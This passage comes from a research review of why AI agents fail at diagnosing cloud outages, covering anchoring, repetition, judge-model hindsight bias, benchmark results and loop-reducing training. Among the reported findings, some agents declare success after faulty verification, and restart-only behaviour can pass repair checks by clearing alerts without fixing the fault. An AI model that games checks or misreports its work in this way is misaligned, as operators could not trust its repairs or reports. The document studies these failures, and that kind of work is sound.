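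Riddell and colleagues suggest that revising the plan may prolong stalled reasoning, even though the model can see its earlier steps. This is plausible because a Plan-and-Execute agent that writes the same plan again returns to the same checks, whereas a ReAct agent that repeats a paragraph can still make a new lookup or give its answer on the next turn. Riddell's thesis adds that when an agent repeated a plan, the scaffold sent it an error message and a suggestion, so these agents stalled despite some help.

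Execution errors probably account for part of the difference too. A run that reaches the step limit has no diagnosis to score, whatever the agent had found by then. The paper shows how much this can matter for another label, excessive speculation. Under ReAct, runs with that label were right more often than others, and only 0.5% of them had an execution error. Under Plan-and-Execute, 80.6% of the labelled runs had one, and they were right less than a quarter as often as the rest. The paper has no such breakdown for repetition. But Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 (4B), which crashed in most of their Plan-and-Execute runs, were also among the models with the most procedural failures, the group of labels that includes repetition.

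### Other explanations for the gap

Differences between models could by themselves produce much of the accuracy gap between anchored runs and other runs. Llama 3.2 and Command R+ anchored more often than the other models, and under ReAct they were also the two least accurate on both datasets. Llama 3.2 was right in 9% of its ReAct runs on GAIA, while the other four models averaged about 30%. Suppose anchoring did not reduce accuracy, and occurred in 60% of Llama 3.2's runs and 15% of the others', which would roughly match the overall rate in the table. Anchored runs would then be right 19.5% of the time and other runs 27.8%, an 8-point difference due entirely to which model was running. Comparing runs by the same model on the same fault would remove this problem.

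The scoring also favours varied hypotheses, because Riddell and colleagues required three per run and counted the run as correct if any of them was right. GAIA has only five types of fault, so three different random guesses include the right type 60% of the time, while one random guess repeated three times is right 20% of the time. An anchored agent that submits three versions of the same idea therefore scores lower, even if its first hypothesis is as good as other agents'. The effect is smaller for complete diagnoses, where the second and third hypotheses added only 2 to 7 points under ReAct on GAIA, compared with 15 to 31 points for the type of fault.

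The requirement also distorted labels in the opposite direction. Runs labelled as having weak evidence for a hypothesis were more likely to be correct than other runs. Riddell and colleagues explain that a model often had a sound first hypothesis but then had to supply a second and third with less support, and the run was labelled because of those. They also note that logs with one problem tend to have several. The average ReAct log had 5.1 labels. Because the comparison takes each label separately, the effect of anchoring alone is unknown.

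A more serious problem is that the judge knew the correct diagnosis. Its prompt contained the whole log, the agent's final answer, and the true component and type of fault. The judge was instructed to use the true cause only as context and not to mark a failure just because the agent was wrong. Knowing the cause might help a judge recognise a misread alert, but it may also make the reasoning behind a wrong diagnosis seem more careless.

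Doctors show this effect strongly. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked physicians to identify cognitive biases in written clinical cases. The physicians couldn't agree on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis, even though they came from a society devoted to improving diagnosis.

A bias of that size could account for the whole gap in the invented example, where the judge labelled 82 of the 283 wrong runs (29%) and 18 of the 117 correct ones (15%) as anchoring. The table would look the same if agents anchored equally often in both groups but the judge was nearly twice as likely to apply the label after a wrong answer.

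No one appears to have measured this bias in Riddell and colleagues' judge, but other judge models are easy to sway. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges an agent's log and tools for checking its work, then added one false sentence about an expert's earlier verdict. The sentence overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. When the two Claude judges changed a correct verdict, they had usually checked the work and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The comparison isn't exact, because Riddell and colleagues gave their judge a true statement and warned the judge not to misuse it, but a warning in the prompt probably wasn't enough to prevent the bias.

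### Anchoring or a correct early diagnosis

A count of the alternatives an agent considers doesn't measure whether an early diagnosis is premature, because that depends on which causes the evidence leaves open. About a quarter of the GAIA cases involve a missing file. If an alert names the missing file, such as a configuration file, an agent may be right to consider only that cause and would waste time listing others.

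The definition gives the judge some room to allow for this, because it refers to "reasonable" alternatives. But every complete answer contains three hypotheses, so the judge has to decide whether the other two were serious. Knowing the true cause can easily influence that decision, making an early commitment look efficient if it was right and like anchoring if it was wrong. The label can also apply to agents that explored a little, because its lowest severity score is for runs with some variety in the planned exploration and some follow-through.

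A fairer test would cut off the log where the agent settles on an explanation, hide the true cause and ask the judge which other causes still fit the evidence. Researchers could also measure the effect of hindsight by giving a judge the same log twice and comparing its labels. Only the stated cause would change, so that the diagnosis appears right once and wrong once.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why such paired tests are useful. A small judge model saw only a customer's request and an agent's final reply, so it could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with such faults, and it flagged the original, correct runs about as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the original runs from the rate on the faulty ones. A paired test for anchoring could delete the passages where an agent weighs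 alternatives and check whether the judge applies the label more often.

Some evidence suggests that a narrow focus harms diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models concentrated on calls between services and overlooked other relations, such as which machine hosts a service. When they removed the alerts about these calls, the share of complete diagnoses rose by up to 7 percentage points in some set-ups. This is stronger evidence than a judge model's label, because the researchers changed the input and measured the result. But the removed alerts were numerous and noisy, so the models may have done better simply because they had less to read.

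Anchoring is easier to recognise when the evidence already contradicts the agent's first hypothesis. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that confirm that a service's connections are normal but don't check the gateway's routing or the configuration. The researchers chose these logs to illustrate different behaviours, so the logs don't measure how common this behaviour is.

### Larger and newer models

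Riddell and colleagues used only open models that a company could run on its own machines, and all six are now old. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues tested several stronger models on all 335 OpenRCA incidents, in 1,675 runs. Each agent had a controller that decided what to examine in the raw data and an executor that wrote and ran the code, then sent back a short summary. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about the logs, and the researchers checked its classifications.

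| Model | Fully correct diagnoses | First anomaly taken as the cause | No check against other data | Steps repeating a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 40.0% | 11.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.4% | 45.4% | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.9% | 45.1% | 19.1% | 5.9% |
| Solar Pro 2 | 5.7% | 34.9% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 34.2% | 35.4% | 7.5% |

The last column appears to count steps, while the others count runs, so it can't be compared directly with the 25% of logs in which Riddell and colleagues' judge found repetition. Repetition varied far more between models than the habit of blaming the first anomaly did. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that OpenRCA's agent also tends to blame the first anomaly.

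Neither behaviour rises or falls consistently with accuracy across the five models. GPT-5 mini repeated itself most and had the second-highest accuracy, while Solar Pro 2 never repeated itself and ranked fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the first anomaly as the cause more often than Claude Sonnet 4 but was three times as accurate. Five models are too few to rule out a link, and either behaviour could still harm individual runs.

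Kim and colleagues attribute the repetition to the two-part design, in which the controller doesn't receive the full record of earlier attempts and so may repeat an instruction that has already failed. If so, the label partly measures how much of that record the scaffold passes to the controller.

Another experiment tested whether considering more explanations would help. For 70 incidents from a bank's systems, Claude Sonnet 4 had to state a hypothesis for each category of measurement. The agent looked at data it had previously ignored, such as memory use, but did not get meaningfully better at finding the cause, because it kept misreading what it found. This counts against the idea that anchoring was the main obstacle. But the agent had fully solved only 4.4% of the bank incidents before the change, or about three in 70, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

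Misreading evidence remains a problem for newer models. In *CTBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in telecom networks, Codex with GPT-5.5 failed 66 of 126 diagnosis tasks, and another agent with Qwen3.7-Max failed 94. The researchers read the failed runs and found that the agents had often used the right commands and seen useful evidence, but then named the wrong mechanism or component, or missed one of several causes. They did not count anchoring or failure to update, so there is no comparable rate for either behaviour in these newer models.

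## Incident benchmarks and repetition in successful runs

Agents in the diagnosis study by Riddell and colleagues had nothing to gain from repeating a lookup. Incident benchmarks are closer to real operations work. The agent searches raw logs and metrics, and in some benchmarks it also attempts a repair on a running system, where the same query can return a different answer a minute later. One study of such runs found repetition in almost all of one model's successful runs.

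### Step counts on AIOpsLab

*AIOpsLab* (2025) introduced an early benchmark of this kind. It runs a demonstration application, injects a fault and asks an agent to detect, locate, explain or repair it. In early tests on seven faults, GPT-3.5 with a command shell averaged 20 steps and detected none. GPT-4 with the same shell averaged 4 steps and detected four. In a ReAct set-up, GPT-4 averaged 11 steps and detected six. In TaskWeaver, a scaffold in which the model acts by writing code, GPT-4 averaged 14 steps and detected only three, partly because it struggled to format its answers as required. Longer runs therefore weren't consistently better or worse.

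*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) later tested a ReAct agent with GPT-OSS 120B on the benchmark's detection, localisation and analysis tasks. The agent succeeded in 28% of runs and used all 45 allowed steps in 33%. The paper observes that such agents often lose sight of their goal once failed tool calls have filled the prompt, but it doesn't count repeated calls.

### Repetition in 310 ITBench logs

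The first agents tested on ITBench solved 13.8% of its outage tasks, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). To find out why agents fail there, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled 310 logs of an agent built with Codex and run with three different models. They took their labels from MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure based on more than 1,600 logs of seven agent systems. A log can have several labels.

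| Model | Logs | Average recall | Kinds of failure per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Recall here means the share of the true root causes that the agent named.

Sebin and colleagues class step repetition, one of the 14 labels, as a benign flaw. It appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, which they take as a sign that it sometimes fails because it doesn't iterate enough.

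Repetition is too common in these runs to be of much use for predicting failure. If each run either found the cause or missed it, Kimi K2 had about 30 successful runs and 75 failed ones, and at least 27 of the successful runs contained repetition. Even if all 75 failed runs contained it too, flagging every run with repetition would flag 102 of the 105 runs, and 74% of those would be failures, compared with 71% if runs were flagged at random. The finding about Gemini 3 Flash is based on only about 25 failed runs. The article also doesn't say whether people or a judge model applied the labels, or how well the labellers agreed.

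Sebin and colleagues explain that an agent may query the same metric several times to check whether a service is stabilising or a fix has worked. A run in *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows why one check may not be enough. A bad software image had broken a shop's checkout service. The agent restored the previous version at minute 65, and the service's health check had recovered by minute 70. An agent that checked only once, straight after the repair, could have concluded that the correct fix had failed and tried a wrong one.

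Checking only once can also make a failed repair look successful. Restarting a service may clear the symptoms for a few minutes while the fault remains. Tian and colleagues therefore count a repair only if the service recovers and stays healthy.

This explanation probably covers only part of the repetition in the ITBench logs. Sebin and colleagues scored the runs on the causes the agent named, not on repairs, and they don't report how many repeated steps followed a change to the system. Some of Kimi K2's repetition may have been wasted but harmless effort.

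### Failures linked to bad outcomes

Other labels were more closely linked to failure. In Kimi K2's failed runs, "premature termination" was up by 46% and "unaware of termination conditions" by 43%. The model often quit just before solving the problem or looped indefinitely. A stricter loop limit would help only with the looping and could make the early quitting worse.

GPT-OSS 120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of its runs, compared with 7% of Kimi K2's and none of Gemini 3 Flash's. As its logs grew longer, it effectively lost the alerts it had started with.

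About a quarter of Kimi K2's failed runs contained "task derailment". When a tool call returned a minor error, the agent often stopped investigating the outage and began debugging its own investigation scripts. This persistence is easy to miss because the script and its errors may change with each fix, and a loop detector that checks for progress could count those changes as progress.

The article is inconsistent about incorrect verification, where an agent checks its answer badly and declares success. It calls this flaw the strongest predictor of failure across all three models and reports that the flaw was 52% more common in Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. But a later list includes it among the flaws an agent can recover from. The article also describes a mismatch between reasoning and action as both fatal and recoverable. An earlier version of the analysis by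 Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave that mismatch only as an example of a fatal failure.

Both classifications of incorrect verification can fit the same data. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash had 75 successful runs and 25 failed ones, and it verified its answer incorrectly in 40% of the successful runs, or 30 of them. If the 52% increase is relative, it would have verified incorrectly in 61% of the failed runs, or about 15. If the increase is in percentage points, it would have done so in 92% of them, or 23. In either case, incorrect verification is more common in failed runs, but most of the runs that contain it succeed, so these comparisons don't justify calling it "fatal."

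### Two definitions of repetition

Riddell and colleagues found that runs labelled as repetitive were much less likely to contain the right diagnosis. This seems to contradict the ITBench result because the two labels cover different behaviour. Riddell and colleagues label a run as repetitive only when the agent repeats itself in what it writes and this delays the analysis, while step repetition in MAST concerns the agent's actions.

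| Invented example | Step repetition in MAST | Repetition in Riddell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After a restart, the agent queries the same metric four times until it settles | Yes | No |
| The agent opens three replies with the same list of checks and carries out few of them | No | Yes |
| The agent writes the same plan and sends the same failing query five times | Yes | Yes |

The article on ITBench describes step repetition only as "looping", so the middle column relies on its example of repeated metric queries.

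The diagnosis study used its label only for repetition that was judged harmful, so the label is more likely to be linked with wrong answers. It applied to about a quarter of the agents' logs, whereas step repetition appeared in nearly all of Kimi K2's successful runs. The agents in the diagnosis study also had no changing system to monitor.

Both results can therefore be right. A fair test would apply both labels to the same logs and separate the repeated queries that returned new information from those that didn't.

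### Stopping at a plausible cause

*Cloud-OpsBench* uses stored snapshots of 754 incidents, so a repeated query can't return anything new. It tested 11 models with a limit of 20 steps and measured the share of tool calls that repeated an earlier call with the same arguments. The share was 3% or less for every model except two small ones, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B.

For each incident, annotators also listed the facts an investigation needed to establish, with alternative routes where any of several kinds of evidence was enough. The next table gives results for four of the models on the smaller of the benchmark's two applications.

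| Model | Average steps | Repeated calls | Runs with complete evidence | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 0% | 39% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.8 | 0% | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.2 | 26% | 55% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 45% | 19% | 21% |

GPT-5 almost never repeated itself, but it often stopped early. In 33.1% of the incidents on this application, it gave the right diagnosis before collecting all the evidence. Qwen3-14B more often collected everything it needed and still gave a wrong answer, which happened in 21.7% of incidents.

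The researchers read 100 correct but incompletely supported diagnoses by three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to the faulty setting or component. In another 22, it guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. In the remaining five, it found the cause by a valid route that the annotators had missed. Even when a diagnosis is correct, an engineer would need any missing evidence before changing a production system.

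The researchers report that some agents that reached a wrong diagnosis had inspected one abnormal service, settled on a plausible cause and stopped before checking others. Other agents found decisive evidence, such as a service configured to run zero copies, but continued with repeated or low-value queries. The researchers don't estimate how common either behaviour is.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, an agent designed for operations work, on 90 problems in a live Kubernetes cluster. In some runs they added noise (brief disturbances unrelated to the real fault). They concluded from the logs that all the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they had to fix.

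In one problem, the front end of a web shop lacked a setting it needed. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed another service's low memory limit and raised the limit, while Claude Code blamed the system that records requests. Both agents were anchored, but without inspecting the front end, they may have seen nothing that contradicted their explanations.

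Persistence is clearer in another problem, where a database had an invalid password and a service that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed a lack of memory, even though a basic network check reached the database and only the login failed. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still settled on memory. Clark and colleagues don't count how often agents ignored such evidence, so the case doesn't show how common this behavior is.

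### Long investigations and scores

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) compares the number of turns models take with their scores on 59 incidents. Each model attempted every incident three times, with a limit of 100 turns. In the May 2026 results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 47%.

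The scoring rule accounts for some of this pattern. An agent submits a list of components that it believes caused the incident. It scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of listed components that are true causes:

score = true causes listed ÷ all components listed

In one incident, the only cause was a network rule that blocked the shop's front end. An agent that submits just this rule scores 1, but an agent that also lists a slow service and the tool that injected the fault scores one third. The longer an agent investigates, the more of these extra candidates it is likely to find. Artificial Analysis and IBM report that this happened to models that over-investigated.

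A long run on this benchmark may therefore be thorough but badly edited rather than stuck. The models also differ in ability, so the comparison can't show what would happen if Gemini stopped after 31 turns. As with coding runs, the link between length and success depends on what researchers compare.

Cloud-OpsBench compares scaffolds running the same model. With GLM-5.1 on the larger application, a ReAct agent averaged 10.2 steps and gave the right diagnosis in 55% of incidents, while Codex averaged 16.9 steps and was right in 67%. The share of runs with complete evidence was 38% with ReAct and 81% with Codex. OpenCode averaged 22.0 steps but did slightly worse than Codex on both measures. Longer investigations can help when the scaffold directs the extra steps towards missing evidence, though the scaffolds also differ in other ways.

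### Repeated repairs

In SREGym, an agent submits its diagnosis before it attempts a repair and gets no feedback on whether the diagnosis was right. Researchers can therefore see what happens when an agent starts from a wrong diagnosis. Stratus can undo a failed repair and try again, and Clark and colleagues counted its attempts.

| Stratus with | Attempts after a right diagnosis | Attempts after a wrong diagnosis | Repaired after a right diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
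|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.88 | 3.82 | 89% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with noise | 1.55 | 1.61 | 77% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.79 | 1.90 | 68% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5, with noise | 1.56 | 1.51 | 70% | 25% |

Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made about twice as many attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and it repaired the system in 62% of those cases. Sometimes an agent noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Other times it misunderstood the cause but applied a familiar remedy that worked anyway. A low limit on attempts would have prevented some of these recoveries.

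The extra attempts may not explain the whole difference. Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model than Kimi K2.5, and with noise its runs often timed out before it could make more attempts. The attempt counts also don't show whether each new repair followed from a new idea.

A successful repair doesn't prove that an agent is good at troubleshooting. Clark and colleagues point out that a program that only restarts services repeatedly can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect. An agent could repeat a useless repair on those problems and still pass. SREGym is designed to avoid this by checking the system's state instead of its alerts.

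Repeated failed repairs do more harm when new faults keep arriving. SRE-Marathon injects about 60 faults into an application during a run, each lasting 4 to 12 minutes, and wakes the agent every two minutes. The ReAct agent with Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions across three runs, and 44 targeted faults it never repaired. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents usually reach the right service but apply a remedy that doesn't fix it.

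In one run, Claude Code correctly identified a service with a bad software image, which had to be rolled back to the previous version. But it first made two configuration changes that had no effect and proposed a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. Three different attempts would be reasonable in many outages, but here they delayed the rollback until minute 52, too late to take effect before the fault ended at minute 54.

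Ineffective actions aren't necessarily a sign of persistence. Tian and colleagues also tested Runbook, a program without a language model that matches each alert to a fixed action. Only four of its 179 actions targeted a fault that it later repaired. Runbook doesn't form hypotheses, so its failures must come from poorly matched remedies. Some of the agents' failures may have the same cause.

Memory may matter too. The ReAct agent starts a new conversation each time it wakes and carries over only the alert history and its earlier incidents, so it can't see the commands it sent two minutes earlier or their output.

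The agent did better with fewer faults, repairing 50% of them in runs with five and 18% in runs with ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. But the shorter runs also left every fault open until the end, which gave the agent more time to try again, so they don't isolate the effect of workload.

### When the tool output is wrong

An agent that rejects a tool's output is sometimes right. Suppose a service is writing errors to its log, but the tool for reading logs is broken and returns an empty result. An agent that keeps blaming the service would fit the definition of failure to update, because the output contradicts its claim. A labeller who didn't know about the broken tool would probably mark the agent's correct reasoning as a mistake.

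Empty output can also be a sign of trouble. *Cloud-OpsBench* describes agents that treated missing logs from a failed component as an absence of evidence, when the missing logs were a clue. The agent may also cause the misleading result itself, for example by testing a connection on the wrong port. The refusal is genuine, but it is not evidence about the outage. In each case, repeating the same query is unlikely to help, but a different kind of check might.

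Abuzakuk and colleagues built RIVA around this idea. One agent decides which property of the system to verify, and another writes and runs the commands. The first agent can't reach a conclusion until K different tools have checked the property. With K = 2, for example, the agents might use the standard log tool and then read the log file directly on the machine. The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab with GPT-OSS 120B and made either the log tool or the metrics tool return empty text without an error.

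| Agent | All tools working | Log tool returns nothing | Metrics tool returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a broken tool, RIVA succeeded in 50.0% of runs on average at K = 2, compared with 27.3% for the ReAct agent. RIVA was also almost 16 percentage points better when every tool worked, so much of its advantage does not come from handling broken tools. Broken tools barely changed the ReAct agent's average, but they hurt it on some tasks. For example, breaking the log tool cut its success rate at locating a fault from 22.2% to 11.1%. On detection tasks, its success rate rose from 50.0% to 62.5%, apparently because it skipped the long logs and went straight to the metrics.

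RIVA's improvement with working tools seems to come more from the second check than from the division of labour between its two agents, although Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of it to the latter. In their results, RIVA with K = 1 has the same two agents but did no better than ReAct.

Requiring different checks can also create a loop. With K = 3, there was rarely a third way to test the same property with AIOpsLab's tools, but the command-writing agent kept trying, and 77% of runs reached the 45-step limit. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest letting the system continue with lower confidence when it runs out of independent checks.

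## Experiments on what causes repetition and what stops it

Logs show that repetitive runs fail more often, but not whether the repetition caused the failures. To test that, researchers have to change something, such as the model's input or what happens after a repeat, and compare the results. Most of these experiments use small models on puzzles, games or desktop tasks. One intervention was tested mainly on coding tasks and another mainly on cloud outages.

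### Forgetting an earlier call

A language model generates each action from the text in its prompt. If a tool call returns nothing new, the next prompt is almost the same as the last one, so the model may well make the same call again. If this were the main cause of exact repeats, agents would repeat a call most often immediately afterwards.

Chen and colleagues' DeLoop paper reports a different result for Qwen3-8B. They tested the model on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into puzzles that an agent solves by calling tools instead of writing code. They took 150 points where the agent had repeated a call and received the same result. At each point, they rebuilt the prompt in six versions and sampled the next action eight times per version. They did the same at 80 points where a repeat was reasonable because the call had returned a different result earlier. The table shows how often the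 model made the same call again.

| What the prompt contained | Looping points | Reasonable retries |
|---|---|---|
| The log from before the call first ran | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same log, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same log, plus a note that also gave the result the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| The log up to just after the call first ran | 4.9% | 5.6% |
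| The full log | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| The full log without the record of the earlier call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

Immediately after first making a call, the model chose the same call again in about 5% of samples. At the point where the actual repeat occurred, it did so in 16.5% of samples, and in 53.3% when the researchers removed the record of the earlier call. The last two conditions differ only in that record, so this is good evidence that forgetting causes repeats. Removing the record had much less effect on reasonable retries, which suggests that the model uses earlier results to determine whether a call is worth repeating.

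The agent had looped at all 150 points, so they aren't typical of its behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore also chose 300 points from 253 tasks before running the test. The model repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the prompt included the record of that call, and in 48.8% when it didn't.

Scaffolds remove records of earlier calls whenever they summarise the older part of a long log. On CodeGym, the share of runs with an exact repeat rose from 29.0% with the full log to 57.3% when the scaffold summarised anything beyond 4,096 tokens. The increase came from runs in which the agent repeated only calls that a summary had replaced, which made up 32.1% of the summarised runs. In another 25.2%, the agent repeated a call that was still in its prompt word for word, which is close to the 29.0% rate with the full log.

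The effect of summaries varied across other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 21.3% to 34.3% with summaries, while Llama 3.1 8B looped in about 44% of runs either way. Coding agents usually have room for far more than 4,096 tokens, so summaries probably cause loops less often in practice than in this experiment.

Looping remained common even when the agent had a record of its earlier actions. When the summary included a list of the actions the agent had tried, 62.7% of runs looped, slightly more than with an ordinary summary. With a trace of every executed call, the rate fell to 52.0%. Forgetting is therefore one cause of exact repeats, but this model also often failed to use a record in its prompt.

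### Imitating earlier mistakes

A log full of the model's own mistakes may also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a long but simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and edited the earlier turns to vary the number of wrong answers. Models made more mistakes later when the earlier turns contained more wrong answers. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

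It is unclear how far this applies to agents that repeat tool calls. On CodeGym with the full log, exact repeats made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. This increase is consistent with self-conditioning, but an agent at a later step also has more earlier calls to repeat, and runs that last that long are probably on harder tasks.

If a model repeats failed calls because it imitates its earlier mistakes, the scaffold should delete those calls from the log. But deleting them would make the problem worse if the model repeats calls because it has no record of them. A compromise would be to replace each failed attempt with a short note of what the agent tried and what happened. At the looping points, a one-line note of this kind worked almost as well as the full record: the model repeated the call in 17.6% of samples with the note, 15.3% with the full record and 43.3%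 with neither.

### Training a model on its own repeats

DeLoop trains a model to avoid exact repeats, using only examples from the model's own runs. If the agent repeats a call at step t, that call becomes the rejected action, y⁻. The preferred action, y⁺, is the first later action that is a different call and isn't itself a repeat. The training then lowers the following loss, where x is the log before step t:

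L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an action, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the repeat to the preferred action. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

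Applying the method to the checkout log from the section on rules shows a weakness. For the repeated restarts at steps 2 and 3, the method would choose the database restart at step 4, which is sensible. But for the status query at step 6, it would skip step 7, because it is the same call, and choose `set memory=2G` at step 8. That would train the agent to change the memory setting when it should wait for the database, so an agent trained on operations logs might learn to stop polling too early.

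On CodeGym with summarised logs, DeLoop greatly reduced looping in all five models.

| Model | Runs with a repeat, before → after | Tasks solved, before → after | Average steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
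| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

For the two weakest models, the main benefit was lower cost. The other three solved 6 to 7 percentage points more tasks. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, this gain mostly offset the drop caused by the summaries. Without training or summaries, they had solved 54.0% and 46.7% of tasks, respectively.

Looping fell partly because agents stopped sooner. At points where the original Qwen3-8B had looped, the trained version submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6% before training. It took the original agent's eventual way out of the loop in roughly 20% of cases, about as often as before training. Shorter runs don't explain the whole effect. In steps 6 to 10 of each run, for example, the share of exact repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

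Stopping sooner did little harm on many tasks. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, it succeeded in 30.1% of attempts and took an average of 2.7 steps. The original model had the same success rate but took 13.0 steps. Training with a higher learning rate made the agent stop too early, after 1.6 steps on average. As a result, only 0.7% of runs looped, but the agent solved just 19.3% of the tasks.

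The training also removed useful repeats. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the share of repeats that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%, but their number fell from about 1.6 per run to 0.3. In the first table's cases where a retry was reasonable, the trained model repeated the call in 36.1% of samples, down from 51.7% before training. Some of the lost retries may have been unnecessary, but a coding agent that is less willing to rerun a test after an edit would be worse at its job.

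On other kinds of task, Chen and colleagues mostly tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained on additional logs from household games and Terminal-Bench. In the household game ALFWorld, it looped in 27.6% of runs, down from 55.2%, but solved only 0.8 percentage points more tasks. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. On Terminal-Bench, the closest test to ordinary coding work, the version trained only on CodeGym made 6.9 unproductive duplicate calls per task, down from 16.6.

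### Fewer repeats without more solved tasks

Chen and colleagues tested whether exact repeats caused many of the failures on CodeGym by adding a blocker that refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of runs in which a repeat was carried out fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but Qwen3-8B solved 25.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 25.1% without it. The model still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before.

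The success rate also rose in some experiments where looping did not fall. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on examples from other kinds of task, 55.3% of its CodeGym runs still looped, but it solved 31.3% of the tasks, more than with DeLoop's own training. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased the loop rate to 63.3% and the share of tasks solved to 29.3%.

Results from Qwen3-14B suggest that even the larger models' gains may not come from fewer repeats. Qwen3-14B originally solved 45.1% of tasks. After training on examples from its own runs, it solved 52.3% and looped in 12.3% of runs. When trained instead on examples from Qwen3-8B's runs, it looped less, in 9.3% of runs, but solved only 44.3% of tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the second set had more than three times as many examples, but if fewer repeats were enough to improve the results, the second version should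 have improved too.

In Qwen3-8B's runs with the full log, repeats that returned a new result were more closely linked to failure (odds ratio 2.00) than exact repeats were (1.62). Near-identical calls, such as the same tool with slightly different arguments, were more common in successful runs (0.68). These figures don't control for task difficulty, but together with the blocker's result they suggest that an exact repeat is often a symptom of an agent's failure to work out what to do next.

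### Finding a better next action

*Stop Going in Circles* tests whether a stronger model can supply that next action. The main agent was Jev, a fast model that scores a list of permitted actions without reasoning about them. When Jev proposed an action it had already taken at least twice in the same observed state, a larger model took over for up to two steps and then returned control.

In one game, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When Jev proposed examining the closed microwave for the third time, the larger model opened the microwave and took out the tomato. Jev then finished the task at step 34. Without help, it reached the 100-step limit.

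The researchers compared this with two ways of breaking loops without a larger model. One took Jev's next-highest-scoring action, and the other removed the repeated action from the list and had Jev choose again. The larger model in these runs was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. None of the tasks involved coding. In MapReader, the agent uses a map to find and fetch objects.

| Agent | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
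|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Jev, next-highest-scoring action | 88.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev, choosing again without the repeated action | 82.8% | 62% | 66% |
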